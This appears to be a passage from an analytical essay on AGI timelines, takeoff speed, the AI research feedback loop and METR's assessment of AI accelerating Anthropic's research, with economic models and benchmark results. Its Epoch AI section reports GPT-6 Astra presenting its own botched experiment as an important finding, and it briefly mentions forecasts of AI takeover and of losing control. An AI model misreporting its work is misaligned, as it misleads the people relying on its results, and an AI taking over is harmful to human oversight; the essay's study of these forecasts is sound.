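| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First version of the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |

Before this, the authors had moved their forecasts to later dates, probably largely because of the pace of progress in 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the general disappointment that August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He had thought it plausible that models would already have time horizons of eight hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but too slow to reach eight hours by then. Much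 larger training runs, including the one for GPT-5, had not produced a very large jump.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the shift that followed in April toward shorter timelines. METR's revised tasks showed faster growth, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The August change was small and reflected better modelling more than new expectations.

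The November revision was much larger. Its main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, so large an effect by then had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways. Most of the resulting forecasts put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February and the end of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028.

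These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they can. The November forecast also relies heavily on one report about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

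*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from others who revised their forecasts at the same time. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition of slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

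### Skill on the tests carries over to real work

A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. Such tasks are easy to use in benchmarks, and reinforcement learning works best on them because the developer can reward success automatically. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Much professional work, such as choosing a research direction, cannot be checked automatically or quickly.

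METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

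Epoch AI has run a more direct test using work its own employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark the output against the standard they expect of staff, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

A score of 65% does not mean AI can do 65% of the job, because models may earn their points on the easier parts. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

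In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

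These results are a serious problem for anyone who infers AGI directly from a benchmark score. Two models with the same index score differed by 17 points on work tasks, so the index doesn't capture something employers care about. The results are less of a problem for the claim that AGI is near. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, while OpenAI's did not rise. Epoch AI had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. The test covers only a few kinds of work at one small research organisation, so it is weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing lawyers or engineers.

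Another test of professional tasks ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, despite its weakness in software engineering. Results on tests of real work evidently depend a good deal on which kinds of work they include.

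Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case against extrapolating from time horizons. He compares such extrapolations with figures on how AI performs inside Google and OpenAI, taking the OpenAI figures from the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). One projection, which converts capability index scores into time horizons, gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of that length. The central estimate for tasks at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, and the estimate for Google is about nine minutes. The projection is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. When Naam matches the projection to the models each company used, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October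 than the projections implied.

Naam's figures are hard to dismiss, but the true gap is probably smaller for two reasons. First, his 26.7 hours is a projection for 80% success, whereas METR's own November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. METR's measured 80% horizons would be much shorter, so some of the gap comes from the projection. Second, as Naam discusses, employees sometimes set impossible tasks, which could severely distort an 80% horizon. If one request in four is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model can succeed more than 75% of the time, however short the task, so every model's 80% horizon is zero.

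Anthropic may also be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, as some of Naam's critics suggest. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam considers irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether its models are much better at everyday research than its rivals' models.

Some objections about AI's real ability have already failed. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in September that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. The open problems that AI had solved by October have made that judgement out of date. Sceptics who relied on puzzles that are easy for people but hard for models have also lost most of their examples. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar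 environments that they must explore and learn to solve, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### The remaining gaps will close in time

One argument for longer timelines is that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but hard to replace after a year, having absorbed thousands of small facts about colleagues, customers and past mistakes. A language model can take in a great deal within one session and can keep written notes, but its weights normally stay fixed after training, and it does not build up skill from experience the way an employee does. Patel made this a prominent argument in 2025, so his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is notable.

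Developers might get around the problem by giving models better notes and longer working memories, or by retraining them often on what they did at work. A model that starts with broad expertise may also need to learn less on the job than a person does. The ARC-AGI-3 result offers some evidence that the problem can be overcome. GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had become better at learning how to solve unfamiliar environments. But learning a short game is much easier than learning a job over several months.

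The growth of time horizons will test whether the need for continual learning is a real obstacle. People can do most 27-hour tasks without learning much, but nobody completes a one-year project using only what they knew at the start. If the obstacle is real, growth should slow once horizons reach somewhere between a few days and a few months. If horizons grow past that range at the current rate, the objection will be much weaker. At that rate, the result should become clear during 2027 and 2028.

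Another gap lies between automating AI research and automating other intellectual work. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings about Anthropic than in an earlier post, which largely confirmed them. One reason is that computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. Tadepalli also thinks that people have concluded too much from the findings. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, which would also have to surpass leading doctors, negotiators and managers. In the project's model, the superhuman AI researcher is a milestone, and further AI research then leads to that broader system.

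People with long timelines usually dispute this step. They argue that AI needs data from each field, some of which takes a long time to collect. An AI researcher can see the result of an experiment within hours, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. Others reply that superhuman researchers could invent methods that learn from far less data, much as a talented person can become an expert in a new field without repeating every experiment. Tadepalli takes no firm position, but points out that METR's report contains no evidence either way. The forecast of a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 therefore has weaker support than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

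AI companies themselves say that important gaps remain. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The company has an interest in appearing close to its goal, so these admissions are more informative than the target date.

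### Late AGI and slow economic effects

The arguments so far concern when capable AI will exist. A separate group of sceptics thinks that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. People often confuse this view with doubt that capable AI will arrive soon, because holders of either view can forecast an ordinary-looking economy in 2035.

The best-known version of the second view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. In their view, AI's effects depend on how people and institutions put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. A hospital that buys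 an excellent diagnostic system still has to reorganise its work, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore told readers who had moved towards their thesis after the release of GPT-5 that a disappointing model is not evidence for it. By the same reasoning, the strong models of 2026 do not refute it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. But he also argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

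The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence would rapidly transform the world. Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will follow so quickly, while Narayanan mainly doubts the rapid transformation. An economist could accept that top-expert-dominating AI will exist in 2028 and still expect employment in 2032 to look much as it does now.

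Cost is one reason for slow economic effects. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven as models advance. Unreliability is another reason, because output that meets most of a standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, as Hong and colleagues point out. The time saved may be small until a model is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, and then a company can hand over the whole task. Economic effects could therefore lag capabilities for years and then catch up quickly in one occupation after another.

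Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and factories would not by itself delay AGI, because AI companies are the most eager users of their own models and need nobody's permission to use them in research. Adoption does affect timelines through revenue, which pays for larger training runs. If sales stopped growing before AI could replace researchers, investors might cut spending and AGI could come later. So far, sales have grown faster than most forecasters expected.

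The two kinds of scepticism imply different outcomes over the next few years. If AGI is far off, even the best models should keep failing tests like Epoch AI's, and AI companies should still need large numbers of human researchers in 2030. If AGI comes soon but its effects are slow, models will pass those tests and AI companies will automate most of their own research, while statistics on employment and growth barely change.

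## Takeoff speed and the research feedback loop

If AI companies automate most of their own research, two opposing effects will determine how fast AI improves afterwards. The research feedback loop speeds up progress, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The need for computing power, data and time also limits research. Economists have modelled the balance between these effects, and METR's assessment of Anthropic estimates how strong the loop already is there.

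### Three measures of takeoff

Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, while Christiano compared how long the economy takes to double. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value.

These measures start and stop at different points, so they can give different results for the same events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028 and all of them in January 2034. World output grows by 19% a year from 2030, as companies adopt AI that automates part of their work. Superintelligence arrives in April 2034, and the economy first doubles within a single year in 2036.

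| Measure | What happens in the scenario | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Three months | Fast |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Output doubles between 2030 and 2034, two years before the one-year doubling | Slow |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Six years | Slow |

The table follows current usage, in which three months is fast, though Bostrom himself would have called it "moderate".

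The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Superintelligence might take five years to develop after human-level AI, while regulation and a shortage of robots keep economic growth near 3%. If robot factories then doubled world output in a year, takeoff would be slow on Bostrom's measure and fast on Christiano's. Bostrom's interval matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI, because it is how long they would have to study human-level systems before far stronger ones exist. The other two measures better indicate how much warning the rest of society would get.

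None of the three measures tests whether progress is continuous. Progress can be continuous but fast, or discontinuous but slow. For example, a new training method might raise AI overnight from the level of a good engineer to that of the best scientists, and then AI might improve little for five years.

### A model of the feedback loop

The simplest model of the loop starts from the idea that the quality of AI software depends on all the research that has gone into it:

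S = R^r

Here S is the software level, such as how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and R is cumulative research effort. The exponent *r* is the return to research. Doubling cumulative research doubles the software level if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, treat *r* as the core parameter of the debate.

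Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research per month, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. The model assumes that effort per unit of time grows in proportion to S:

dR/dt = k × S

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, but the research now runs twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the time it takes compared with the previous doubling:

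2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. With *r* = 1.2, each takes about 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. The table uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
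|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 44 months | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 23 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 18 months | 28 months |

The first two doublings take about 11 months if *r* is 0.7 and 8.5 months if it is 1.2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. By the tenth doubling, the difference grows to almost 18 years.

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so in the model software improves continuously until it becomes infinitely good. With *r* = 1.2, this happens after about 41 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it more loosely, for an acceleration that compresses years of advances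 into months or less. No real system can improve without limit, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

The table also leaves out the extra labour that full automation would bring at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models. If this labour made research five times as fast, every time in the table would be a fifth as long.

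### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the accelerating range. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a loop that fades out.

Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

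That figure depends on a second exponent, λ, for how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. The simple model sets λ to 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The historical estimates average 1.4, which would mean that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This seems too high, probably because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers and the estimates include some of its effect. With λ at 1 and the same *r* of about 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

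Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growth in computing power probably biases *r* upwards too. Other errors could bias it downwards. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several weaker ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a genius. The labour data are also poor, because Ho and Whitfill had to measure labour by the number of people who published papers in each field. An *r* above 1 is therefore plausible, but the historical record does not establish it.

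### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Labour is the only input in the simple model, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by designing better experiments or picking the most promising ones. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarce one caps research however plentiful the other becomes. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming both inputs matter equally at the start.

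| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the best-known estimates, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded to each 1% fall in its relative price by raising computing power per employee by more than 1%, computing power and researchers were substitutes. The paper's main estimate of this response, σ, was 2.58.

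Whitfill and Wu then replaced total research computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford near the scale of its biggest models, because a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results span nearly the whole range from easy substitution to none.

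The choice between them depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. People who doubt the bottleneck point out that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and that automated researchers could improve these predictions. People who expect a bottleneck reply that some methods work at a small scale but fail at a large one, so researchers eventually have to run large tests. More efficient algorithms do not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. If σ is below 1, software alone could produce an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find over time. In that case, human researchers could have started one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

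Their data cannot settle the question. They have only 27 observations, and they assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change the elasticity, but if the ratio shifted over the decade, the elasticity could change a great deal, especially in the version that counts large experiments.

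Companies could produce better evidence themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Computing power may also limit what better algorithms can achieve, even after researchers find them. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If most improvements are like this, automated researchers could discover algorithms that bring large gains only after the company builds more data centres.

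### Other limits on the loop

Large training runs can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the fifth doubling of software already takes less than three months, so developers could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. They might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model or by shortening runs with more efficient methods, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

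Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much research can speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest could not proceed without it, research could never run more than ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency allow a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If a company gained only efficiency, its growing number of AI researchers would still have to wait for people to make the same few decisions.

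AI may also speed up some parts of model-building much more than others, which would produce a temporary spurt in progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If this code currently uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer could only double its efficiency. AI is likely to help most with work like this, where results are easy to check, and less with choosing a new design for a whole model.

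For similar reasons, the loop could speed up AI's progress in optimising algorithms without speeding up its progress in skills that depend on slowly gathered data. Takeoff might then be fast in mathematics and programming but slow in most of the economy.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined whether such a loop was already operating at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

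Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
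| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

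METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The company also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

A one-time jump could produce a similar pattern, since the Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably believe in a jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that view hard to hold, because they continue the steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the later trend still had to be 1.63 times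 as steep as the earlier one. Some lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but it may be smaller than a doubling.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, or about 1.3 times under the 1.4 estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

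People still direct most of this work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. But Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

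Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the assessment. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

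Other circumstances limit the assessment. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

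The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can at least compare the published benchmark estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 and mostly point to some acceleration. The 80% figure rests largely on evidence that nobody outside METR and Anthropic has seen. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for takeoff speed, but it too rests largely on unseen evidence, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

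Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR pilot study the year before, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

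### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from effective compute. Researchers improve only one part of it, the algorithms. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Writing *a* for the old exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *t* for that of training compute, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

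(2(a + t) − t) / a = 2 + t/a

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress without faster compute growth. If efficiency grows threefold, a more common estimate, it would have to be 3.5 times as fast. Cotra calculates a factor of 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

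The second step adds experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important and that σ is 1, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays on its old path, doubling the output requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. The speed-up to labour is therefore between 4 and 9.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips made up for the growing difficulty of research. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI now speeds up labour about tenfold. Cotra compares this to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is usually a bigger gain than giving each researcher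 a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Each step magnifies errors in the one before. If overall progress is 1.4 times the old rate instead of 2, and algorithms improve tenfold a year, then algorithmic progress has sped up only 1.7 times, and labour about 2.8 times before the final adjustment. The second step is even more sensitive, because it depends on labour's share of research output. For algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 21 times if its share is 30%, 6.3 times if it is 50%, and 3.7 times if it is 70%.

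The calculation is also indirect evidence against a severe compute bottleneck at present. With σ at 0.5 and the same equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so AI labour could not produce an acceleration of 2.5 times. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share, σ at Anthropic is probably not far below 1, or AI has found ways to get more out of each experiment. A severe bottleneck could still appear when labour is 100 times as productive instead of ten.

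### How reliable reported productivity gains are

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR reasonably regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR decided at random whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks had taken about 20% longer with AI.

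The tools were much weaker then, so the trial is not evidence that AI slows down programmers in 2026. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the results unreliable. The follow-up's speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times are probably too low, because many developers refused to work without AI. Finding a comparison group that works without AI gets harder as AI improves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure how long people spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

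METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research, and found that the survey provided little evidence for this claim. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even an accurate answer of "12 times" would describe something different from Cotra's estimate. Someone who finishes each programming task 12 times as fast may still wait as long as before for a training run. Researchers also take on less valuable work when it requires less effort. Anthropic's staff presumably used to skip the experiments they thought least likely to succeed, so running those adds less than running the same number of their first choices would. Anthropic reported that code per engineer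 increased eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, but for the same reason, this does not mean eight times as much research.

These objections weaken the tenfold estimate much more than they weaken METR's estimate of doubled progress, which relies on benchmark scores and other internal data instead of employees' impressions. There are better reasons to doubt the doubling: benchmark estimates vary widely, and other causes, such as hiring, may explain more of it.

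### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong this effect must be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that it would continue even if computing power and human staff stopped growing. They take the return to research to be about 1, so each doubling of software efficiency must at least double research effort. In their data, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so research effort must rise by roughly 15% for every point.

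They compared this with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026. This followed a rise of about 16 points since early 2025, when AI probably helped little. That works out at about 9% a point, which is probably an overestimate. They concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

METR's later findings do not clearly change that conclusion. According to dprkay, Anthropic's version of the index now rises by about 29 points a year, or 14 to 15 points in six months. If the speed-up employees reported rose from 4x to 12x between April and October, it grew by about 8% per index point. Meeting the 15% condition would have required a rise to about 30x. This comparison is very rough, because the two surveys differed and the two indexes are not identical, but it shows how progress can double in speed before the feedback loop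 is strong enough to run on software alone.

A fast takeoff is possible even if the research loop does not meet that condition. Anthropic and its rivals are still buying chips and hiring people, and revenue from better models pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues find that these economic loops add to the research loop, so together they can produce a lasting acceleration even when neither could alone. The economic loops are slower because companies have to build data centres and chip factories. If acceleration depends on them, AI progress could keep speeding up for years, but construction would limit its pace.

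## Compute overhang: whether delay makes later progress more sudden

If the pace of building data centres limits how fast AI can improve, a delay could loosen that limit by letting a compute overhang build up. Some people argue against any slowdown for this reason.

"Compute overhang" has no agreed definition. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post, reports that researchers use several and recommends either defining the term every time or avoiding it. Most uses refer to unused hardware or inefficient software.

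### Unused hardware and inefficient software

In the first sense, an overhang is hardware that a developer could suddenly apply to AI. The LessWrong post suggests measuring it by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) focuses on running AI instead of training it. There, an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful systems when the software for the first one arrives. For example, one commenter on the AI Impacts blog estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but needed only about eight to run it, so the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies.

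In the second sense, an overhang is the gap between the compute that first produced AGI and the compute a more efficient design would need. A large gap means AI researchers could get much more capability out of the same chips just by improving the algorithms.

These two overhangs can move in opposite directions. In the table, which uses invented numbers, AGI requires a million units of effective compute (compute used times efficiency), and the best possible algorithms have an efficiency of 10,000.

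| How AGI arrives | Compute used | Compute available | Efficiency | Unused hardware | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, through a breakthrough in algorithms | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2028, through heavy spending | 4,000 | 4,000 | 250 | None | 40 times |
| 2034, after slow progress in algorithms | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 | None | 1,000 times |

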